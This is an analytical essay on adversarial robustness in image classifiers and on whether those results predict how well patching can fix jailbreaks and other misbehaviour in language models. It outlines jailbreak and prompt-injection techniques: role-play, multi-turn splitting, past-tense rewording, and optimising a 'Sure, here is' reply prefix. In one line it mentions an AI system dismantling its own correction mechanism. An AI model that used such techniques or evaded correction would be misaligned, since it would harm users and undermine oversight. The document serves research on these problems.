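Salvatore and colleagues consider the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. For "cat", the set contains every possible image that the network gives a cat probability above 90%, including those that look like nothing to a person. They sample from this set by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the cat probability, until it passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in.

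Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Samples that spread equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest have a ratio of 10. If one of the ten directions has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2. A second measure estimates the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. With too few samples, this estimate is too low, so it gives only a lower limit for the networks.

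| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All that an ordinary network confidently accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| All that the most robust networks confidently accept | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |

The paper's headline comparison, between 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions and about 20, mixes the two measures, but the difference is enormous by either one. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's classes span more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, gives similar results, and they were no different when Salvatore and colleagues replaced the description of a class with random letters.

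A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any given picture, so an attacker would have only a short way to go. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random among all possible pictures with D values. To reach the ellipsoid, an attacker has to match it exactly in each of the D − d directions where it has no width, and each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. The benchmark lets an attacker move every value by 8/255, which gives a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid therefore explains why more dimensions would help an attacker, but not why attacks this small succeed.

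The researchers then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, and both held. More robust networks had classes that spanned fewer dimensions, and those classes were farther from a random starting picture. The squared distance was about 600 for the classes with the fewest dimensions and dropped towards zero as dimension rose. In the most robust networks, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes, with participation ratios between 80 and 140, looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

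This evidence doesn't establish that high dimension causes the failures. Adversarial training may lower dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can be fairly robust with almost no reduction in dimension. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce dimension. A direct test would be to train networks to do this, without adversarial training, and see whether they become robust.

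The sampling method may also produce some of the correlation. Random noise spreads almost equally in all 3,072 directions. When a network is easy to fool, the search barely has to change the noise, so the samples keep nearly its full dimension. The search has to go farther to fool a more robust network, which makes the samples more alike. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily small changes fool the network. The 90% threshold is also harder to reach for robust networks, which assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the correct class on typical test pictures they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for ordinary networks.

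The comparison with people is also uneven, because it sets all the images a network would assign to a class against only existing photographs. People would still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images they would recognize as cats must have far more than 20 dimensions by a strict count. That set could still be much narrower than the network's in most of those directions, which may be the difference that matters.

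The geometric idea could apply to any model with a very large input space. Salvatore and colleagues expect something similar in language models but have not measured it. Text is made of discrete symbols, so a measurement would first require suitable equivalents of variance and distance.

### Attacks that also change what people see

The few recognisable horses and dogs suggest that adversarial training can change what a network responds to. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, looked for the same change by showing attacked images to people. They took ImageNet classifiers trained against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 3 and attacked them with perturbations of up to 30. Online volunteers saw each attacked image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine animal categories.

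At the largest perturbation size, about 90% of the volunteers' answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Depending on the target, people could be led to see a dog as a bird, a crab or a fish. Attacks of the same size designed to fool an ordinary network had very little effect on people, and so did random changes. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit, did not make people choose that animal. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

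These changes are visible, though small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. A change of size 30 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, roughly five times the usual ImageNet bound of 4/255. The experiment therefore does not show that people fall for attacks inside the standard bound.

The match with human vision shows that the robust networks had learned something general. If training had removed only the particular weaknesses it targeted, there would be no obvious reason for the remaining weaknesses, to perturbations ten times as large as those used in training, to match those of human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the result as a sign that better and perhaps more expensive training could eventually remove adversarial examples. A commenter on the essay disagrees and thinks adversarial training is "merely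 patching symptoms" by making the network pay less attention to certain features.

Gaziv and colleagues' results are hard to square with the commenter's view, at least in its strong form. Playing down a few features would not by itself let an attacker work out how to turn a picture of a dog into a convincing crab. But the repair is incomplete. People needed changes about twice as large as the networks did to be misled equally often, and inside the standard bound, robust networks still misread many pictures that people recognise. Networks trained against changes of size 1 were worse guides to human errors than those trained at size 3, but training at size 10 brought no further improvement. So just training against larger changes does not seem to be enough to close the rest of the gap.

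## What happens outside the trained set

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from attacks inside the bound the developers trained on. An attacker who can edit an image could also rotate it slightly, change its colours or add fake snow. How much the training helps against these changes depends mainly on whether the attacker can choose among them.

### Why one bound does not cover another

In a picture with only two colour values, an L∞ limit of 8 steps allows every change inside a square around the original, and an L2 limit of 10 steps allows every change inside a circle. If a network changes its label only when the first value rises by more than 9 steps, it resists every attack within the L∞ limit, but an L2 attack can fool it by raising that value by 10. The reverse happens if the label changes only when the two increases add up to more than 15 steps. The largest total within the L2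 limit is about 14.1, so every L2 attack fails, but an L∞ attack can raise both values by 8 for a total of 16.

The two shapes differ far more with 3,072 values, because the usual L2 limit allows a much larger change to any one value, while the L∞ limit allows a much larger change overall.

Shifts and colour changes can fall outside both trained sets. If a white line one pixel wide runs down a black picture, moving it one pixel sideways changes 192 values by the full 255 steps, which gives an L2 size of 13.9 against a limit of 0.5. Raising every red value by 16 steps makes a picture slightly redder, but the change is twice the L∞ limit and four times the L2 limit. Training within either limit does not constrain how the network classifies such pictures.

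Protection against one kind of change can rule out protection against another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for the made-up problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong clue and thousands of weak ones. The paper adds an attacker limited by the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The strong clue is +1 or −1, so an attacker with an L1 limit of 2 can reverse it. Changing the weak clues by the same total has almost no effect, because 3,072 of them add up to about 166. The original problem's L∞ attacker can reverse the weak clues but not the strong one.

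A classifier must therefore rely on the weak clues to resist one attack and on the strong clue to resist the other. No classifier can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for L∞ changes combined with small shifts, since shifting a picture by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically can put the strong clue in any of 49 positions.

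### Training on several kinds of change

Failures outside the trained set are less severe on real pictures. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L∞ changes at half the usual limit, and it classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under those changes. When the attacker could use either L∞ or L1 changes, accuracy fell to 16.4%. When the attacker could use either L∞ changes or small rotations and shifts, it fell to 8.7%.

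They then trained networks on two kinds of change, generating both attacks for each picture and using the more damaging one. Accuracy rose to 61.1% for the L∞ and L1 pair, and to 65.7% for L∞ with rotations and shifts. Judging by networks that each trained on one kind, accuracy could have reached about 66% and 71% if the two kinds did not conflict. The conflict therefore lowered accuracy by about five points in each case, while adding the second kind to training raised it by 45 and 57 points.

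Results were much worse on MNIST digits with three norms. Separate networks resisted L∞, L1 and L2 changes well, but a single network trained on all three reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works against L∞ changes but masks the gradients for the other two attacks, so training missed many of the changes that fool the network.

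An attacker can also combine changes that the trainer considered only separately. Combining a partial rotation with a reduced L∞ change lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%. Training against each additional kind of change requires another attack on every picture, so computation grows in proportion to the number of kinds.

Progress since then has been slow, even when all the norms are known in advance. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 39.65% accuracy under L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and 18.23% on CIFAR-100. In the same comparison, the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) gets 35.84% and 15.21%.

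### Attacks the trainer did not foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested how well training on one attack protects against others. They wrote attacks that search for the most damaging fog, snow, striped noise or change to a picture's compressed form. They trained 48 networks on the 100-class ImageNet subset, each on one of eight attacks, and scored them on a scale where 100 roughly matches the best network trained on the attack being tested.

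An ordinary network averaged 14.0 on six attacks it had not trained on. Training on L∞ changes of up to 4 steps raised this to 42.3. Raising the limit to 16 steps improved the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average on the six others to 37.5. A test using only L∞ attacks would have shown the improvement but not the drop. The best single type of training used L2 changes and averaged 50.7. Training on L2 and L∞ together took twice the computation and averaged 50.9. One of the six attacks was L1, which is similar to L2, so the averages for L2 training may be slightly high.

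Kaufmann and others later revised the test suite. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks against the suite's eight core attacks and four others. The table shows some of the results.

| Attack | Network trained on L∞ | Network trained on L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 51.0% | 29.4% |
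| L2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| Glitches | 75.9% | 80.3% |
| Recolouring | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| Pixelation | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Small local shifts of pixels | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Average over all 12 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| Worst of the 12 for each picture | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The L∞ network averages 48.4% accuracy on the eleven attacks it never trained on, almost as high as on the one it did. But some of those attacks are mild, and the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network to show how much of the 48.4% is due to the training. If the attacker can pick the most effective of the twelve attacks for each picture, accuracy falls almost to zero.

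A larger comparison also found a large gap between average and worst-case performance. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against 180 attacks (nine kinds at 20 strengths each). It divided each network's accuracy by that of a small network trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Random guessing would get 10% right under any attack, so all 16 networks did worse than guessing under their worst attack.

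Many of the 180 attacks are stronger than any the networks were trained on. By the leaderboard's count, training on L2 changes of up to 0.5 covers less than 3% of them. The scoring partly accounts for this, since the specialised networks also do worse on strong attacks.

More data, longer training and larger networks did not help with the worst case. Adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average score but barely changed the worst-case score. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks got worse at resisting attacks that warp the picture. Larger networks often did worse on both measures, perhaps because they fitted the training attack too closely. But on the standard benchmark, more pictures and larger networks both helped.

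Anyone patching open-ended misbehaviour is in the same position as these trainers, because nobody can list all the inputs that trigger it. If images are a guide, training on known failures should help with many unfamiliar ones, perhaps half as much as training on those directly. That could help a lot when nobody is searching for failures, but it would help very little against someone who tries several kinds of attack and keeps whichever works.

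### Defining the set by what people see

A trainer could instead try to specify a much broader set. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to cover every change that people would not notice. No formula for that exists, so they used a substitute called LPIPS, which feeds two pictures through a neural network and measures how far apart its internal responses are. They collected about 14,000 judgements from people on whether an original and an altered picture differed. Across the attacks, LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

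They then trained networks on attacks bounded by this distance. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, their best network got 32.5% right when the attacker could choose among L∞, L2, compression, local shifts and recolouring, although it had trained on none of the five. A network trained on L2 changes got 12.3%, and one trained on L∞ changes got 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacks bounded by the perceptual distance beat one trained on all four test attacks, by 27.8% to 21.4%. It took a quarter of the time to train, but was less accurate on clean pictures, at 71.6% against 84.0%.

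Training on a broader set of perturbations gives much better transfer to the narrower sets that lie mostly inside it. But networks are still far from robust to the broader set itself. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset. The broader set also leaves out visible changes that don't alter what a picture shows, such as an added sticker.

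*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture, with no bound on perturbations, provided that every human judge agreed it was clearly one or the other. A model could decline to answer, but had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. One confident mistake would break it, and the first model to remain unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize money.

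Letting the model abstain on anything strange makes the demand more reasonable. Without the bound, though, an altered picture can no longer be assumed to keep its original label. People have to judge every submitted picture, so the rules limited each team to ten attacks a day. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), which describes a later contest, still said that nobody had studied such attacks thoroughly.

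### Updating a defence as new attacks appear

Developers can also wait for a new kind of attack and then retrain, as companies do with deployed products. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on L2 changes, then updated it for local shifts, L∞ changes and recolouring in turn. Each update used only the newest attack and took ten passes through the training images.

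| Stage | Hours | L2 | Local shifts | L∞ | Recolouring | Worst of the four for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on L2 | 8.7 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| Update for local shifts | 2.8 | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% | 5.9% |
| Update for L∞ | 1.6 | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 7.7% |
| Update for recolouring | 3.1 | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |

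Each update protected against the attack it targeted, but the protection against local shifts had almost disappeared two updates later. After all three updates, an attacker who was free to choose the attack succeeded nearly as often as at the start.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, found a similar pattern with a larger collection of attacks. They retrained a network that had been trained on L∞ changes, using one attack after another for three passes each. Summed over all the attacks they measured, the losses in accuracy outweighed the gains. Training on norm-bounded changes helped against most other attacks, such as blur and fog, but training on most of those other attacks weakened protection against norm-bounded changes.

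They blame the distance that the parameters move during an update. In a simplified analysis with one old and one new attack, the average loss over the two will not rise as long as

$$\|\Delta\theta\| < \frac{2\,\|\nabla R\|\cos\psi}{\lambda}$$

Here Δθ is the total change to the parameters, and R is the average loss over both attacks. ψ is the angle between the gradients of R and of the loss on the new attack alone, and λ measures how sharply R curves. When the two gradients are nearly at right angles, only a very small update is safe. This favours switching between attacks every few batches over finishing training on one before starting the next.

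Training on old attacks along with the new one prevents most of the forgetting. The table compares several ways of doing this, from experiments by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues. The hours include the initial training.

| Method | Total hours | Clean accuracy | Worst of the four for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the newest attack only | 16.1 | 90.4% | 2.5% |
| Updates on one known attack per batch | 15.7 | 86.6% | 29.4% |
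| Updates on the most damaging known attack for each picture | 26.8 | 83.6% | 36.0% |
| One known attack per batch, with a smoothness penalty | 26.9 | 87.6% | 34.9% |
| Training from scratch on the most damaging attack for each picture | 61.1 | 84.3% | 37.4% |

Updating therefore came close to matching full retraining with less than half the computation, though full retraining did better on two other image datasets. Each of the three updates also took longer than the last (4.0, 5.6 and 8.5 hours), because using the most damaging known attack meant testing every image against every attack known so far.

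Other researchers add new parts to the network so that later updates overwrite less. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, freeze a large pretrained model and, for each new attack, add a small selector that chooses among shared add-on modules. After updates for L∞, L2 and L1 changes on ImageNet, they report 38.21% accuracy under all three, compared with 29.29% for ordinary adversarial training. Both figures are probably too high. The test attacks ran for only 5 to 15 steps, and every method's accuracy under all three attacks equals its accuracy under L1, so the paper may have reported the lowest of the three figures instead of counting the images classified correctly under every attack. The longer sequences consist largely of different searches for small pixel changes, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds of change.

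The smoothness penalty in the table limits how far an attack can move the network's scores. With a stronger penalty in the initial training on L2 changes, the network classified 31.3% of images correctly under the worst of the four attacks before any update, compared with 1.2% without the penalty. The three later updates added less than four points. This general constraint did more than the updates against attacks not included in the network's training, although the tests for local shifts and recolouring were single 20-step searches, much less thorough than AutoAttack. Against all twelve attacks, the best network trained with such penalties classified 8.4% of images correctly.

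## The argument from images to open-ended misbehaviour

Several researchers take the image results as a warning about language models, whose developers cannot list the inputs that will trigger misbehaviour. If patching falls short on a problem as tidy as the norm bound, they argue, nobody should expect it to succeed on an untidy one. In full, the argument runs:

1. On the image benchmarks, a program can recognise a failure, the bound fixes the attack set, gradients find failures cheaply, every attacked picture comes with a label, and researchers agree on how to score a model.
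2. Years of patching under these conditions have still left a large gap.
3. Developers who patch open-ended misbehaviour in language models have none of these advantages.
4. A method that falls short with these advantages will do no better without them.
5. Patching will therefore leave at least as large a gap in language models.

The image results support premises 1 and 2 well. Premise 3 is a factual claim about language models. People who make the argument seldom state premise 4, though the conclusion depends on it.

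### Carlini's warning

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, made this argument to alignment researchers in his 2024 talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He suggested that their field might look like his in ten years. He said adversarial examples should have been easy to study, because anyone who can train a network by gradient descent can also attack it by gradient descent. People had no such method for compiled software and had to find its bugs one by one.

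Researchers still repeatedly misjudged their defences. Carlini showed a recording in which he attacked a defence that a leading security conference had published that year. The defended network classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. Under the inventors' own attack, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%, which should have worried them, since an attack that raises the loss ought to lower accuracy. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

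Carlini then turned to the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2020 it had been rising in a nearly straight line, which pointed to about 90% by 2024, but it reached only 73.71%. He suggested that researchers may have made the problem too hard by letting the attacker see the whole network and change any pixel, but said that they had made very limited progress after more than nine thousand papers.

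"Plateaued" is fair for CIFAR-10, where the record rose by 22 points from 2018 to 2020 and by only 8 in the next four years. But adversarial training raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about three quarters, and accuracy on ImageNet was still rising with more computation in 2024. Carlini's warning that his listeners could end up with "nothing to show for it" is therefore too harsh for the image work.

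Someone in the audience asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since a prompt has far fewer parts than a picture and each part comes from a fixed list. Carlini agreed that it might, but he was more concerned about measurement. He said he could find out within two days whether a new image defence worked, and he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

### What language-model developers lack

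Two position papers from early 2025 compare the problems in detail. Rando, Carlini and colleagues argue that research on attacks has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently reached much the same view. The table sets their comparison against the five advantages in premise 1.

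| Advantage | Image benchmarks | Language-model safety |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable failure | A program compares two labels | A person or another model has to judge the reply |
| Bounded attack set | Every picture within ε of the original | Any text, over any number of turns |
| Cheap search | Gradients with respect to the pixels | Text changes in jumps, so gradients give poor guidance |
| Free labels | Copied from the original picture | Someone has to decide what a good reply would be |
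| Agreed score | Accuracy under AutoAttack on fixed test pictures | Judges, test sets and model versions all vary |

Much of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Early studies searched each reply for set phrases to decide whether a jailbreak had worked. Later ones used another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, even a useless one, and that a strong attack may fool the judge too. A defence could run the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. People also have trouble judging replies, since few can tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

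Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmarks combine different kinds of harm in a single score. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although certain models do this for anyone who asks because their developers never trained them not to. The score therefore reflects what developers wanted as well as how well the model resists attack.

Attacks on language models lack a bound partly because prompts vary so much, but more fundamentally because some outputs, such as bomb-making instructions, are unwanted whatever the prompt. An image classifier, by contrast, should change its answer when a picture of a cat becomes a picture of a dog, so researchers needed a limit that would keep the picture a cat. Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit to place on prompts. Attackers can invent a role for the model to play, spread a request over a long conversation or hide it in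 a very long prompt. Those who have the model's parameters can also retrain it. Yet defining an attack as "any prompt that produces harmful text" is too broad, because it includes asking the model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just typed in.

Searching for failures is harder too. Automated attacks usually try to make the model begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", because a program can raise the probability of those words step by step. A model that resists this may still give the instructions in response to another request. In early 2025, both papers reported that people found better jailbreaks than programs did. According to Schwinn and colleagues, automated attacks often failed even against undefended models, while attacks that combined human-written prompts with automated search succeeded almost every time.

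Weak search makes patching harder because developers find fewer failures to train on and cannot tell how many they have missed. Image researchers can test an attack by removing the limit on how much it can change the picture. The attack should then always succeed, because it could replace the picture with a different one, so if it fails, something is wrong with the test. Language-model researchers have no equivalent check. When an unrestricted attack fails, the model may be robust or the search may be poor. Automated attacks may well have improved since early 2025, but better search would not determine what counts as harm.

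Companies also change their models without notice, often to block an attack that someone has just reported. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but outsiders cannot tell whether the model has improved or the company has added a filter. In the image field, independent tests broke more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such tests for large language models, because attacking one takes much more time and computation.

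Premise 3 is still too sweeping. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page. If the instructions are to send an email, a program can check whether the email went out. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to build more problems where success can be checked this easily. They suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives one particular hidden input, so that researchers know a successful attack exists and can recognise it at once. They also admit that such problems can miss what matters. People, not automated attacks, discovered that rewording a forbidden request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time.

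The secret-key model would also be a good test of premise 4, because it involves a language model but keeps most of the advantages of the image problem. If patching still left a large gap there, the comparison with images would look much stronger.

Schwinn and colleagues attribute the slow progress with images mostly to bad research habits, above all the pursuit of benchmark scores without careful testing. If they are right, that is encouraging, since a new field could avoid those habits. Bad habits explain why so many rival defences collapsed, but they don't explain the limits of adversarial training, whose scores barely change under stronger attacks.

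### Enumeration and the size of the input space

Stanislav Fort, one of the inventors of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, also compared the two problems in 2024. He argued that in both, people are trying to give a machine an ability that they have but cannot spell out. The machine agrees with them on nearly all ordinary inputs, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a search can find a failure near any input even when failures are too rare to meet by chance. Fort sees adversarial training as removing these failures one at a time, and expects it to stop working with larger images and more classes. He thinks the same approach has given language models only superficial guardrails, which leaves them worse off than image classifiers.

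The sharp fall in robust accuracy from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 fits this prediction. ImageNet fits it less well, because its best model does nearly as well as the best CIFAR-10 networks despite larger images and many more classes, though the bound on perturbations is half as large. Adversarial training also seems to teach networks more than fixes for individual failures. And since Fort's own defence collapsed under a thorough attack, the method he criticises works much better for now than his replacement.

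Fort later worked with Salvatore and colleagues, who call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem" for alignment. They found that the images accepted by the most robust networks vary in about 250 dimensions, while photographs vary in about 10. This difference is much bigger than it sounds, because volume grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with two positions in each direction has about a thousand points in 10 dimensions and about 10^75 in 250. The directions in which a network's accepted images vary also match those of real photographs barely better than chance.

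Salvatore and colleagues suspect that language models have the same weakness. They think that for any given next word, there are probably exponentially many gibberish strings after which a model would confidently predict it. If they are right, this would support premise 4 by showing that the same obstacle exists in both settings. Their claim about language models is still a conjecture, and even for images their evidence does not settle whether high dimension causes the failures.

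### A disagreement from 2018

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, prominent writers on AI alignment, disagreed about this before most of the present evidence existed. Christiano had proposed building trustworthy AI systems with current machine-learning methods. Yudkowsky named the difficulty of making such methods robust as one of their two critical disagreements. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Zack Davis, quotes both sides.

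Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a network learned. These are inputs that look normal by the standards of the training data but that the network doesn't label as its designers intended. He predicted that by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive form of supervised learning would still have squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the problem if Goodfellow could use it. But he believed that computing power alone wouldn't remove the squiggles, even with all that is available in our universe.

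Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite. Elsewhere in the exchange, he said that developers can retrain a model that does badly on unfamiliar data. He saw a harder problem where even a few errors are too many, as when a system dismantles the mechanism meant to correct it.

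Yudkowsky's time-bound prediction has held up. Companies are now trying to build human-level AI, and attackers can still find errors in the most robust image classifiers. Those classifiers are also less accurate than ordinary networks on unaltered pictures.

The evidence is fairly favourable to Christiano's claim about what would happen with enough resources. Most of the gains since 2020 came from larger networks and more pictures. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted implies that a network trained on perfect pictures could match people's accuracy on attacked pictures, given an absurdly large but finite amount of computation. If the extrapolation holds, it counts against Yudkowsky's claim that computing power alone could never be enough. It doesn't refute the claim, because a network could match people's accuracy under AutoAttack and still have flaws that a much more capable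 attacker would find.

The two forecasts are therefore more compatible than they seemed in 2018, because adversarial training could work in the limit and still be far too expensive when people need it.

### Davis and Dai on what the repair would have to cover

Davis's essay argues that this matters for alignment because a learned judgement of whether an action is good may be right on nearly every natural case, yet be unsafe to use as the target of an enormous search for actions that score well. Early writers on alignment had a different worry, that designers would leave something out when they told a machine what people value. Networks that learn from examples seem less prone to this. Image generators, for example, don't omit nostrils from faces.

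Davis is cautiously optimistic that better training can deal with this, citing the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues made robust as well as the animal pictures of Gaziv and colleagues. Once attackers could make large enough changes to fool the digit network, many of the changes made sense to people, such as rubbing out part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7. Davis takes such results as a clue that robust networks see much the same digits and animals as people do, but warns that nobody has solved the problem.

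Wei Dai, the commenter who thinks adversarial training merely patches symptoms, also asked how anyone would apply it to the search that worries Davis. The trainer needs to specify which attacks are allowed, and may have to allow all of them if the "attacker" is a superintelligence rearranging the world to score well. The trainer also needs correct labels, but a situation slightly different from one people have judged good isn't necessarily good. Asking people about each new situation would be slow and costly, and they might answer wrongly, because human values may have adversarial examples too.

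For this last point, Dai cites the same experiment that encouraged Davis. In it, an attack on a robust network also made people see a crab in a picture of a dog. This shows that the network has come to resemble human vision, but also that the people who supply the labels can be fooled. Dai concludes that alignment needs more than adversarial training, and suggests first working out how philosophical reasoning should proceed, then using the answer to extend human values to unfamiliar cases.

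His objection about attacks and labels matters more for patching, and it doesn't depend on whether adversarial training treats symptoms. Even with a perfect result on images, a developer would have neither a set of attacks nor a source of labels for open-ended behaviour. Davis's evidence is about whether networks can learn a robust concept when someone supplies the attacks and the labels.

### More knowledge does not mean an easier target

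Image researchers know more about the failures they are trying to remove than language-model developers do. The argument also needs the image task to be no harder than the language task. Let R(k, t) be the reliability that patching reaches when a developer has knowledge k about the failures and the task has difficulty t. Extra knowledge shouldn't make patching worse, so for the same language task

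$$R(k_{\text{text}},\, t_{\text{text}}) \;\le\; R(k_{\text{image}},\, t_{\text{text}})$$

Premises 1 and 3 take the argument this far. To compare the result with what happened on images, it also needs

$$R(k_{\text{image}},\, t_{\text{text}}) \;\le\; R(k_{\text{image}},\, t_{\text{image}})$$

and this holds only if the language task is at least as difficult as the image task. Premise 4 takes that for granted. The notation also flatters the argument by assuming that one scale of reliability fits both tasks, when nobody has defined a language-model equivalent of 75% robust accuracy.

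The image task seems unusually demanding. A classifier must give the one right answer out of ten at every point in the ball around a picture. It cannot decline to answer, and a single error anywhere in the ball counts as a failure on that picture. A classifier that always answers "cat" withstands every attack but scores only 10%. A language model that refused every request would be useless, but it would never explain how to build a bomb, which shows that avoiding a particular harm demands less than being right everywhere.

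The image task is simple in another way. The required answer is the same throughout the ball, so the network only has to learn that small changes don't matter. Many judgements don't follow that rule. Another commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a tiny change to a business plan can reverse the right answer about whether it will be profitable, and doubts that anyone could build a robust classifier for such questions. Davis replies that every plan still has a correct answer and that the problem is with the tools. Either way, the right response to a language model request can be just as sensitive to small changes, since one changed word may turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

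So the image researchers' greater knowledge doesn't establish premise 4, and the demands of the image task don't refute it. The difficulty of the language task depends on what a developer wants the model to do, which could range from never stating a particular fact to always acting as people intend.

The image results also show that knowing about the failures was not enough to fix them. There must have been another obstacle, perhaps a shortage of data or the way networks come to rely on fragile features. If the same obstacle limits language models, their developers face it in addition to lacking the advantages that image developers had. If it doesn't, the image results are little guide to how well patching would work for a language model developer who somehow found the failures and the right replies. In either case, a model that accepts images as well as text is still vulnerable to image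 perturbations.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Patching does help against image perturbations. Adversarial training has made image classifiers far more robust, and it gives some protection even against changes the trainer never considered.

A more careful conclusion is that patching does not reach very high reliability in the worst case. The evidence strongly supports this for images, with the methods and computation used so far. The best results fall well short of human performance, and security would require exceeding it. If an attacker had an independent 1% chance of success on each picture, a hundred pictures would give a 63% chance of at least one success. For language models, the conclusion depends on premise 4. It is a reasonable expectation, and the missing advantages make it more likely, but the image results alone cannot establish it.

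The strongest conclusion, that patching cannot make an AI system safe, requires several more premises. A person or process must find the remaining failures. At least one of those failures must cause serious harm before anyone can intervene. The system must also have no other safeguard, such as an output filter or a limit on what it can do, that reliably catches the failures patching misses. Each premise could hold for some systems but not others.

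Rando and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They say there is "little hope" for vaguer problems if researchers cannot make progress on carefully defined ones, and they recommend more work on the defined ones. In his talk, Carlini advised alignment researchers to make sure the adversarial-example problem isn't part of the problem they choose, "because if it is, you're going to lose". He said there were many ways to do this, which would make little sense if a system could be safe only once its model withstood every possible input.

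## Where language models may be easier to patch

Patching could still work better on language models than on images, because language models have advantages that a classifier on the standard image benchmark lacks. They can refuse requests and reason before replying. They take words as input instead of pixels, and they already encode a lot of information about what people consider harmful. Companies can also add other safeguards around them.

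### Refusing instead of answering

A language model can avoid a harmful reply by refusing, without working out a correct one. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers therefore expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than attacks on images.

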